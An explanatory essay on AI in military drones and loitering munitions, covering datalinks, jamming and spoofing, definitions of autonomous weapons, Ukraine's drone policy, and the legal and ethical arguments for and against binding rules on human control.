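# AI in Drones and Weapons Systems, and the Security of the Networks That Control Them

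## How a military drone is controlled and what AI adds

Military drones are aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that carry no crew. Armies use them to watch the enemy, carry supplies and attack. In most attacks, a person some kilometres away still steers the drone by radio while watching live video from its camera. Artificial intelligence (AI) here mostly means software, trained on large sets of examples, that takes over parts of that person's work, such as finding a vehicle in the video and following it as it moves. The war in Ukraine has become the main testing ground because both sides fly small attack drones in very large numbers and try to cut the links that guide them.

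Armies have to decide how much of an attack to leave to software. They also need radio and computer security to protect the control infrastructure (the links, ground stations, software, servers and networks through which people command weapons) from an enemy who wants to block, monitor or use it. Both problems arise between a drone's launch and its strike.

### From launch to strike

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft whose pilot flies it using the live picture from its camera. It usually has four rotors, a battery and an explosive charge. A circuit board called the flight controller reads motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the speed of each motor to keep the drone level or turn it as the pilot commands. Hobby drones work the same way, and none of this needs AI. Larger drones add a satellite-navigation receiver, and some carry a thermal camera for use at night.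 The more capable models also have an onboard computer, a stronger processor that can use the camera picture to send the flight controller steering commands in the pilot's place. The cheapest drones have no such computer, so they need a pilot to interpret the picture and steer.

The datalink carries the operator's commands to the drone and returns pictures and readings such as battery level. Most datalinks use radio, sometimes relayed by a second drone, but others use satellite, mobile-phone or cable connections. The operator's end of the link is a ground station, made up of an antenna, a hand controller or laptop, and a screen or goggles. The ground station connects to the command network, which units use to share maps, orders and video. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call command and control the "connective tissue" between people and robots. They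 list limited bandwidth, delay and unsteady signals among the difficulties of using robots in harsh conditions.

A strike begins when a reconnaissance drone films, say, a vehicle under some trees. An analyst marks the vehicle on a shared map, and a commander assigns it to a drone crew. The crew launches an attack drone, and the pilot flies it to the location, searches the video feed, identifies the vehicle and dives the drone at it. Another drone then films the result so that the commander can decide whether to strike again.

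AI can be used at nearly every step. Before launch, it can sort intelligence or propose targets, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir, sorts intelligence. It merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts, and uses computer vision (software that finds, classifies or follows objects in images) to pick out vehicles and buildings. The example of a system that proposes targets is Israel's Lavender. According to accounts that Israeli intelligence analysts gave to reporters, Lavender scores people on such things as calling patterns and changes of address, and ranks them for possible attack.

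In flight, software can estimate the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored images, which helps when satellite navigation fails. It can draw a box around each object that resembles a vehicle and add a label and a confidence score. It can also track one object from frame to frame and steer the drone towards it, which is called terminal guidance when done in the last part of the flight. Software can also choose which object to attack and, after the strike, compare images to estimate the damage.

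These tasks fail in different ways. A navigation error may waste a drone, but an error in target choice may kill a bus full of people. For this reason, Wood and colleagues want people to name the system and the task rather than argue about "military AI" in general.

### Following a target and searching for one

Drones with the same camera and processor can behave very differently in the last kilometre before the target. On some, the pilot marks a truck on the screen and the software tracks it. The software finds the same patch of the picture in each new frame, so it hardly needs to recognise trucks, and its typical error is to slip onto something nearby. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a one-way attack drone that can circle an area before it strikes), worked this way. They could pursue a selected target after the link to the pilot had failed, according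 to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

The other drone's software has a description of a type of target. It searches an area and attacks an object that fits the description. No person has marked or identified that object as a target before the attack, so who or what gets hit depends on the quality of the description.

Sellers blur this difference. Wood and colleagues found the phrase "last mile" autonomy used both for weapons that make the final choice of target within limits set by people and for weapons that switch to software only when the link drops. A buyer or arms inspector therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether a person or the software picks the target. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, for instance, advertises a "Last Mile module" for precise targeting after communication is lost.

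Searching for a type of target is also much older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, flies to an area, detects emissions from enemy radars and dives on the source. It selects targets by a fixed rule about radio signals, without machine learning. According to Just Security, the Harpy is arguably autonomous under the American definition, and Wood and colleagues say that certain older anti-tank and anti-ship missiles also make the final target selection themselves. Machine learning widens the range of things that software can search for. A radar can be identified by its signal, but software has to recognise a parked truck or a person with a rifle by appearance, against clutter, from odd angles and in bad light.

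### Jamming, spoofing and compromise

An enemy can interfere with this chain in three main ways, and they call for different defences.

Jamming means transmitting noise that keeps a receiver from picking up a radio signal. An enemy can jam the link up to the drone to block the pilot's commands, or the link down to block the drone's video. The jammer must be powerful enough and within range, and the effect ends when the drone leaves the area or the jammer stops transmitting. The crew usually notices at once. Encryption can keep an enemy from viewing the video or sending false commands, but it does not prevent jamming.

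Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver takes for real ones. The usual target is satellite navigation. The drone calculates a wrong position and flies to the wrong place while every instrument reads normal, so the victim may find out late or never. Imitating a real signal convincingly is harder than jamming it with noise. Both are forms of electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment.

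Compromise means unauthorised access to a system that lets an intruder read, alter, block or command it. The intruder may get in through a tablet, a server, a stolen account or a software update, and can do so from another continent. A jammer affects the drones near it, while an intruder in a shared server may affect every unit that relies on that server. The intruder may also choose to change nothing and watch where the crews are.

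Computer vision gives an enemy another way to attack a drone, because a decoy or disguise can fool the camera without any interference with the radio or computer. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons (DoD, 2023) lists decoys, jamming, spoofing, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of weapon failure. It also lists human error and faulty code, which can make a drone fail with no enemy involved.

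### What counts as an autonomous weapon

That policy, Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Hepworth and colleagues call its definitions the most commonly cited. Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

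The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, point them out, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides which specific target or group to attack. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "a general class of targets or a specific type of target" does not. A drone sent to hunt any tank of a given model is therefore an autonomous weapon in American terms.

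Some weapons are harder to classify. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time it arrives. If the drones now search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. The definitions also use different tests, since an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what people intend it to do. DoD counts some missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. These procedures make such a missile semi-autonomous even though its hardware might pass for that of an autonomous weapon.

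Soldiers and campaigners often speak instead of a person's place in the decision "loop":

- **In the loop:** the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. The chief executive of the American company Anduril described its Altius drone this way in 2023: the drone finds a possible target, and the operator decides whether to attack or abort.
- **On the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles work like this, since a crew has only seconds to react.
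- **Out of the loop:** after launch, no person approves or supervises the choice of target. The Harpy is the standard example.

DoD classes weapons with a person on the loop as "operator-supervised" and counts them as autonomous, not semi-autonomous. The person's role can vary for the same machine, because it depends on settings and orders as well as engineering. Anduril, for example, has marketed the same Altius as having an operator "on the loop". Remote supervision also requires a working datalink. If an enemy jams the link, the supervisor can no longer intervene, and the weapon continues unsupervised unless its designers made it stop.

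Governments have argued for more than a decade about how to define autonomous weapons, partly because the definition determines which countries' weapons a treaty would cover. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, contrast a broad view, shared by DoD and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), with more demanding ones. The broad view includes missile interceptors and even landmines, while the more demanding views can leave no weapons in the category. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this definition had a political purpose, and the ministry has since softened the wording. China declared support for a ban in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues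 call the criteria behind that support technologically and logically implausible.

States have since moved closer to a shared definition. On 4 September 2026, an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for these talks, agreed by consensus on a description of *lethal* autonomous weapons. It describes them as combinations of weapons and technical components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Nearly 130 countries accepted the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is one element of a possible future agreement and is not yet binding, so there is still no shared legal definition.

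The text also leaves open which components count as part of a weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of parts, while the final version requires only that the parts operate together. The group's chair considered the meaning unchanged, but the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a distant server may confirm it, and the nearest weapon may strike. Read literally, the final version could make the sensor and the server parts of an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to give them the legal review required for new weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues for treating the software that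 merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. There is a good practical case for this view, because an inspection of the drone would miss target selection that happens on a server.

### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever the weapon is called. Three of its duties matter most here.

Distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the soldiers and military objects. They also may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete military advantage. Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing a less harmful weapon or moment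 where they can, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

Image recognition can help with part of the first duty. It helps less with the second, because a camera image doesn't show the military value of destroying a particular truck on a particular day. The third requires a person or system that can notice a change and stop.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that become targets through their use. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, yet look the same. The radars that the Harpy attacks belong to the first, safer group. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because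 the weapons would have to recognise when someone is surrendering or injured.

### Moving the decision onto the drone

A pilot who flies the drone can carry out these duties until impact, but only while the datalink works. Jamming, hills and distance can all break the link, which gives armies a reason to move work onto the onboard computer, starting with steering and then perhaps finding and choosing targets.

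A drone that needs no radio link in flight has no link for an enemy to jam or break into during the attack. The risk moves to the software. An enemy now gains more by fooling the camera, or by tampering with the target descriptions and updates before a crew loads them onto the drone. A mistake in the training data can do similar damage, and a fault in shared software can affect every drone that uses it. Without a link, the operator receives no video and so cannot notice the error or call the drone back.

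## The case for more autonomy in weapons

Governments, drone makers and some scholars think these risks are worth taking. Ukraine argues that a smaller army under constant jamming needs drones that can finish an attack alone. An older, humanitarian argument is that machines could spare civilians whom frightened or vengeful soldiers would kill. The United States and Russia argue that existing law already covers these weapons. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. For example, a Ukrainian officer who wants terminal guidance on every drone may also want a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets.

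### Military necessity

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre that Ukraine's defence ministry set up in March 2026, calls AI "our asymmetric response to the enemy's numerical advantage" in the ministry's *AI-driven army*. He told the Associated Press, for *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, that it is "about our survival". *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from CSIS, cites Ukrainian officers and manufacturers who want to replace soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems. CSIS calls this an "existential necessity" for an army that has far fewer people than Russia's and little time to train them.

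Jamming, the shortage of people and the speed of combat all come up in this argument, and they justify different amounts of autonomy.

Of the reasons for giving weapons more autonomy, jamming justifies the least autonomy. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes a weapon finishing an attack after electronic warfare has cut off the operator. This needs only a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as the operator chose the target first.

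The shortage of people strengthens the case for autonomy. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while manual flying took extensive practice. A drone programmer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that with autonomous weapons a single operator could control strikes on several targets at once (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). But an operator can't watch five drones make their final dives at the same time, so directing five means either approving targets in quick succession or leaving more of the search to the software.

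Operators are also in danger. Russia has formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt them. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that an operator should be able to fly a drone "from any city in the country", with autonomy to follow later. Distance alone would protect the operator. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. An army can therefore take soldiers off the battlefield without letting software select targets, if it has enough operators and working links. Ukraine argues for more autonomy because it often lacks both.

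Speed is the argument that justifies the most autonomy, because any human approval takes time. In Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026), Tsvok said that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop, but that AI systems could eventually outpace people, who would then slow decisions down.

### What Ukraine says it is aiming for

The ministry says it aims to equip all front-line drones with computer vision and AI. It says more than 70 such systems are already in use and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. Ukraine was far from that goal in 2024, when, according to CSIS, its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and the country built nearly two million drones in total.

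Putting computer vision on every drone would not make them all autonomous weapons. The same ministry statement says a human operator makes "the final decision on target selection and engagement". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, and CSIS found no definition of them in Ukrainian law. The limit on autonomy therefore seems to rest on ministry rules, which are easier to change than a statute.

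Some of the people behind the policy want to go further. Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* reports that Fedorov announced the 100% goal at an event where a promotional video promised "a fully automated frontline, not held by people but by robots". He later became defence minister, and President Zelensky dismissed him in the summer of 2026. Soon afterwards he told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that "robots and drones should be doing the fighting wherever possible". He expected the war to reach a stage in which autonomous systems attack targets, and said Ukraine had already tested such a system in Crimea. Some experienced generals have called his ideas fanciful or naive.

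### Would necessity justify any weapon?

Any losing army can say that its survival depends on a particular weapon, even poison gas. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that this will always conflict with humanitarian law to some extent.

Ukrainian officials reply that they want less autonomy than the objection implies. "It is not about 100% autonomy, but about effectiveness on the battlefield," Tsvok says in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defense AI Center A1*, adding that people must keep control of final decisions. A legal reply is that an army cannot plead necessity as an excuse for breaking IHL, because the states that wrote its rules had already weighed military needs against humanitarian ones. Russia, which makes its own case for autonomous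 weapons, accepts this in principle, saying that attacks with them must not be indiscriminate or aimed at civilians and that the damage must be proportionate to the military necessity.

The legal reply works well for gas, which treaties ban, but less well for autonomous weapons, because whether to ban some of them is still in dispute. Tsvok's reply appears sincere, but it holds only while requiring human approval is a small disadvantage on the battlefield, and his remark to Reuters suggests that the disadvantage may grow. Necessity alone sets no limit on autonomy, so the limit has to come from law, policy or the weapons' own unreliability.

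The necessity argument also depends on the software hitting the marked target more often than a pilot with a failing link would. The operator must have a clear enough picture, and enough time, to make a real choice before the link fails. Russia must also be able to jam most other kinds of datalink but not to fool the cameras cheaply. The case would be much weaker if cable-guided drones worked as well or if painted decoys defeated the software.

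### The humanitarian argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known humanitarian case in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He compared machines with soldiers as they really behave, citing a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines surveyed reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that all civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

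Arkin thought a robot could do better than a human soldier for several reasons. It has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target, even if the delay means its destruction. It feels no fear or desire to avenge dead friends. Under stress, people tend to discard information that contradicts what they expect to see. Arkin gave the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and argued that designers could build machines without this weakness. A robot might also combine data from more sensors than a soldier can before firing, and it could report abuses by the soldiers beside it.

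Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" to put this into practice. When one part of the robot's software proposes an attack, the governor checks it against constraints taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks it if it breaks any of them. The default is not to fire. Arkin expected robots to behave better than human soldiers, though not perfectly, and he did not think the technology was ready. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet that standard, but opposed a permanent ban.

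The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defends a similar position in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), arguing that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning. Research in psychology suggests that bias, fear and anger distort real soldiers' decisions. It is fair to insist on comparing machines with real soldiers, since a civilian gains nothing from a human decision that is worse than the machine's.

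States also make this argument. The United States, in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), told the CCW group that one of the main challenges was how to use the technology for humanitarian and security benefits. The Russian Federation went further in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, claiming without data that it was "common knowledge" that autonomous weapons can outperform a human operator and make fewer errors. It listed the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of human error. That is an odd item for a humanitarian argument, because those attitudes can also lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order.

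Russia's use of drones shows how much depends on the commander. In *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy points out that Russia's cable-guided FPV drones give the pilot a live picture and the power to abort until the end of the flight. Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians deliberately. In 2025 short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, 120% more casualties than the year before. Mako takes this as evidence against Russia's claim that such technology improves compliance with the law. The attacks are also a problem for campaigners who ask for human control, because these weapons had it. An ethical governor might have blocked the attacks, but an army that wants to hit civilians would not install one.

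Arkin's robot also differs a good deal from the drones now in use. A small quadcopter on a one-way flight has no need to protect itself, but it cannot wait long for a better look because its battery lasts only a few minutes. The governor also cannot correct the camera software's mistakes. If the software labels a farmer with a rake as a soldier with a rifle, the governor will check the wrong facts and may let the attack proceed. The humanitarian case therefore depends on software that can tell civilians, the wounded and the surrendering from legitimate targets at least as well as real soldiers do, including when the enemy dresses or hides to confuse it. It also depends on commanders who set the constraints honestly and keep them when the war is going badly.

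### The argument from existing law

American and Russian opposition kept a UN conference in November 2026 from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Both governments say that international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies to these weapons, which almost nobody disputes. The two governments also consider IHL sufficient, though for different reasons, while most other states do not.

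The United States holds that the law binds people, and that its duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions already require human judgement. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), it told the CCW group that much more work was needed to understand how the existing rules apply. American delegates also object to any single standard of control. Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain why in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026): a system defending against incoming drones may need less live human input than a loitering munition over a crowded city. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which depend on the weapon and the mission, along with realistic testing and legal review.

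In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" in the draft text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations called that too weak, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which campaigns for a ban. Good faith concerns what a commander honestly believed rather than what the commander could do, which is the test for control. A commander may therefore launch a weapon in good faith and have no means of stopping it.

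Russia puts more weight on each state's freedom to decide. In its 2024 submission, it saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions, and it said the same of military AI in general in its submission the following year. It calls human control important but wants each state to choose the form, which could be limits on the types of target or the area or duration of an attack, or simply testing and better reliability. Russia says that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, so on a literal reading a second machine could do the supervising. It rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as having no general relation to law.

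Russia also wants each country to review its own weapons. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons, but Russia notes that it does not oblige them to publish the results, and opposes a common procedure for autonomous weapons. Its proposed definition covers only "fully autonomous" systems that work without any operator involvement, and it wants no special restrictions on the highly automated weapons that armies already have. Several other governments share part of this last concern. They told the United Nations, for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), that certain air and missile defences should not count as lethal autonomous weapons, because they are defensive, follow fixed rules and have served for decades without legal controversy.

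Much then depends on whether national reviews work. A review can approve a weapon only if tests predict how it will behave in combat, and software makes its behavior harder to predict. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers train small models that they can quickly update and retrain as the battlefield changes. A drone that passed a review in spring may therefore be running different software by summer. When a government keeps its reviews secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether they are careful or just a formality.

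The American delegation adds that fixed standards would handicap its forces against adversaries who face no such limits. A treaty would be meant to limit those adversaries too, so this argument holds only if they would refuse to join or would cheat undetected.

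## The case for prohibitions and binding rules on human control

The ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and a large coalition of campaign groups agree with the American and Russian governments that IHL already applies to autonomous weapons. But the ICRC, the Secretary-General and the campaigners also want a treaty, because states interpret IHL differently and can loosen their own policies whenever they like. The United States may already have loosened its policy. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that a January 2026 Defense Department memo apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

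### The two-tier proposal

The ICRC has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It argues that a commander who launches one does not choose or know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, yet every strike has to be lawful. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that the commander must judge, before activation, every strike the weapon might make across its whole area and running time. Nobody can do that for a weapon that may meet thousands of different objects over several days, but a commander might be able to for one that attacks only warships, in one stretch of empty sea, for an hour.

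The first tier of the proposal bans autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that attack people directly. The second tier allows other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The rules would also cap the area, running time and number of attacks. As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, and a weapon that nobody can switch off must be able to destroy or disable itself.

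How much the first tier would ban depends on the meaning of "unpredictable", which states would have to settle. The ICRC worries especially about software that goes on learning after launch, but it also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. Modern computer vision nearly always relies on machine learning. Developers can freeze a model before launch so it does not change in flight, but they still cannot fully explain why it labels one shape a tank and another a tractor. On a broad reading, the treaty would ban almost any drone that picks its own targets by camera, and the second tier would cover mainly older, rule-based weapons such as the Harpy. A narrower reading would allow a frozen model that had done well in realistic tests.

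Campaigners back the same structure. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign with 270 member organisations, welcomed the ICRC's position as "a very significant step" in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's founders, wants a somewhat wider treaty. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, proposes a general duty to keep meaningful human control over any use of force, by police as well as armies. The proposed treaty would ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, as well as weapons that target people. By Human Rights Watch's count, at least 129 countries favour negotiating a binding treaty.

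António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In his 2024 report, he calls for a ban on weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL. That wording is looser than the ICRC's, since a government can always argue that its own weapon complies. But Guterres also describes the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line that states must not cross. He and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the call in August 2026 (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The deadline will pass without a treaty, because states at the November conference could not agree to start negotiating one.

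### Three drones under the proposal

An interceptor that finds and rams other drones by itself is an autonomous weapon, but a fairly easy one to justify. Its targets carry no crew, and enemy weapons count as military targets by nature. Automatic guns already shoot down missiles in a similar way, under human supervision. The maker would still have to show that the interceptor can tell an attack drone from one that sprays crops or delivers medicine.

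The limit on place is harder to reconcile with air defence, because an interceptor protects a city by attacking above it, and the wreckage falls on the people below. Read strictly, the ICRC's text would keep autonomous interceptors away from the places that most need them. Negotiators could make an exception for air defence or, as several governments would prefer, leave such systems out of the treaty altogether.

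A drone locked onto a tank by its operator falls outside the proposal, since the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it locks onto a target someone has already defined. Ordinary IHL still governs the attack. Human Rights Watch's general duty would also apply, and the operator would presumably meet it by identifying the tank on a clear picture shortly before the strike. The proposal would cover the drone if it lost the tank and started looking for another, because the software would then be choosing the target. As long as designers prevent that, most of the terminal guidance that Ukraine wants against jamming would remain legal.

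The drone that searches a town for vehicles would fail almost every test, because "vehicles" is not a category of military object and the town contains civilians. Existing law probably forbids this attack. The ICRC, for example, calls it an indiscriminate attack to use a weapon set to attack a type of troop carrier where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it.

The treaty would restrict even a better version of the same drone, one that attacks only tanks and rarely makes a mistake. Under existing law, a commander could weigh the risks and might lawfully send it into the town. The treaty would forbid the mission while civilians were there, however good the software. It might allow the drone to search an evacuated field for 20 minutes, if the drone also passed the predictability test.

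### Can a machine make the judgements the law requires?

The first argument for these rules is that IHL depends on judgements about context that software cannot make. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft would look the same on camera whatever the motive, but a civilian who steals the weapons to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy becomes a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts.

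Surrender is just as hard to recognise. Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. In sensor data, a soldier bending to put down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A swarm that could not recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, and an army that fights on the basis that there will be none commits a separate violation, the denial of quarter.

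Defenders of autonomy reply that mines and missiles also kill without judgement. A cruise missile cannot detect that a school bus has just stopped beside its target. The law accepts this because a person makes the judgement at launch, as a commander also does with an autonomous weapon.

Mines are a poor example for the defenders, because states have repeatedly restricted them as indiscriminate. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them. States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most of them banned mines that a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC's proposal makes the same distinction between people and objects.

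The user of a missile knows what it should hit, and roughly when and where, so the user can check that place for civilians. The user of a searching drone has to consider every object it might meet. This difference shrinks as the search becomes shorter and the area smaller, so the argument supports limits on place and time better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons. It is strongest for weapons that attack people, because a person's legal status can change within seconds.

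### The responsibility gap

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills. The programmers may have warned of the machine's limits and could not foresee everything it would do. The officer who launched it did not choose the target. The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use the weapon if none of them can fairly be blamed. Philosophers call the absence of anyone who can fairly be held responsible the responsibility gap.

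Human Rights Watch finds a similar gap in the law. Commanders are criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. An operator may be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, and cannot punish the weapon afterwards. Many war crimes also require intent or knowledge, which an officer who honestly trusted the software would lack. Victims could try to sue the manufacturer, but American law largely shields defence contractors from such claims.

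The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible. States told the United Nations that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The ICRC also holds that a person always decides to attack, and that using a weapon whose effects one cannot predict amounts to firing blind. An officer who does that breaks the law by launching the weapon, so a court would not need to treat the drone as a disobedient subordinate.

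This reply closes much of the gap, but it doesn't help when a weapon passes careful tests, the officer uses it as instructed, and it kills a family because of a flaw nobody knew about. Criminal law may then have no one to convict. The same can happen when a guided missile's steering fails, and few people conclude that guided missiles are immoral. But software makes such cases harder to investigate, because a court may never learn why the drone struck that house. States could reduce the problem by requiring armies to keep records and by promising compensation without proof of fault. A treaty with these terms would only partly address Sparrow's concern, which was about blame rather than payment.

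### Dignity

Another objection is to how autonomous weapons kill, whatever the result. A weapon that targets people compares sensor readings such as heat, shape and movement with a stored profile, and strikes when they match. Human Rights Watch argues that this reduces a person to data. No human considers the value of that person's life at the moment of the attack, and a machine cannot do so because it cannot suffer or die. Christof Heyns, the late UN expert on unlawful killings, thought that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death.

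The comparison with older weapons does more damage to the argument from dignity. A gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away doesn't consider the soldiers in it one by one, and neither does the crew that launches a missile at a barracks. If dignity requires considering each victim individually, most modern warfare violates it. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may satisfy it if all it requires is that some person decide to attack. Supporters of the humanitarian case for autonomy also point out that a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly honours the victim's dignity.

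Campaigners can answer that the gunner chose that trench, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill anyone who fits its profile. That difference is real, but it is hard to say why it should matter so much to the person killed. It is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's line between people and objects. An autonomous weapon that recognises and destroys a tank also kills the four soldiers inside on the basis of a sensor profile, and the proposal could allow it. Dignity supports a ban on weapons that target people, but treating them differently from weapons that destroy crewed vehicles needs another justification, such as the greater difficulty of identifying people lawfully.

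### Cheap weapons and the threshold for war

The remaining argument is about the spread of these weapons to many governments and armed groups. Several states told the United Nations that leaders may use force more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. Opposing autonomous weapons might also react to each other faster than people could intervene, turning an incident into a battle. States also worry that terrorists and criminals could acquire them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned in November 2026 that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026).

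A government that wants to fire on protesters has to find people willing to do it. Human Rights Watch cites research suggesting that most people strongly resist killing, and fears that machines without that resistance would help tyrants stay in power. The threat of being attacked by such machines might be enough to deter people from protesting.

These are forecasts, and remotely controlled drones already cause part of the problem, because they also spare the attacker's soldiers and armed groups can buy them. Autonomy allows larger attacks, because an attacker no longer needs a trained pilot for each drone.

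The best objection to a ban is that it may restrain only those who choose to comply. A terrorist group will not sign a treaty, and a government can hide software more easily than a missile factory. Examples from the ICRC itself partly support this objection. The ICRC says the 1995 ban on blinding lasers succeeded because states agreed to it before anyone had fielded the weapon. But autonomous weapons are already in use, though mostly against objects. Military powers still keep anti-personnel mines because they will not give them up before their rivals do.

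The mine treaty still brought a large fall in the number of victims, so a ban can save many people even if some countries don't join. A ban could also discourage companies from selling finished weapons that attack people, even if it could not stop a determined group from building a crude one. Whether these benefits outweigh the disadvantage to armies that comply depends on how much military advantage the banned weapons give, which nobody has measured publicly.

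### If the software became accurate

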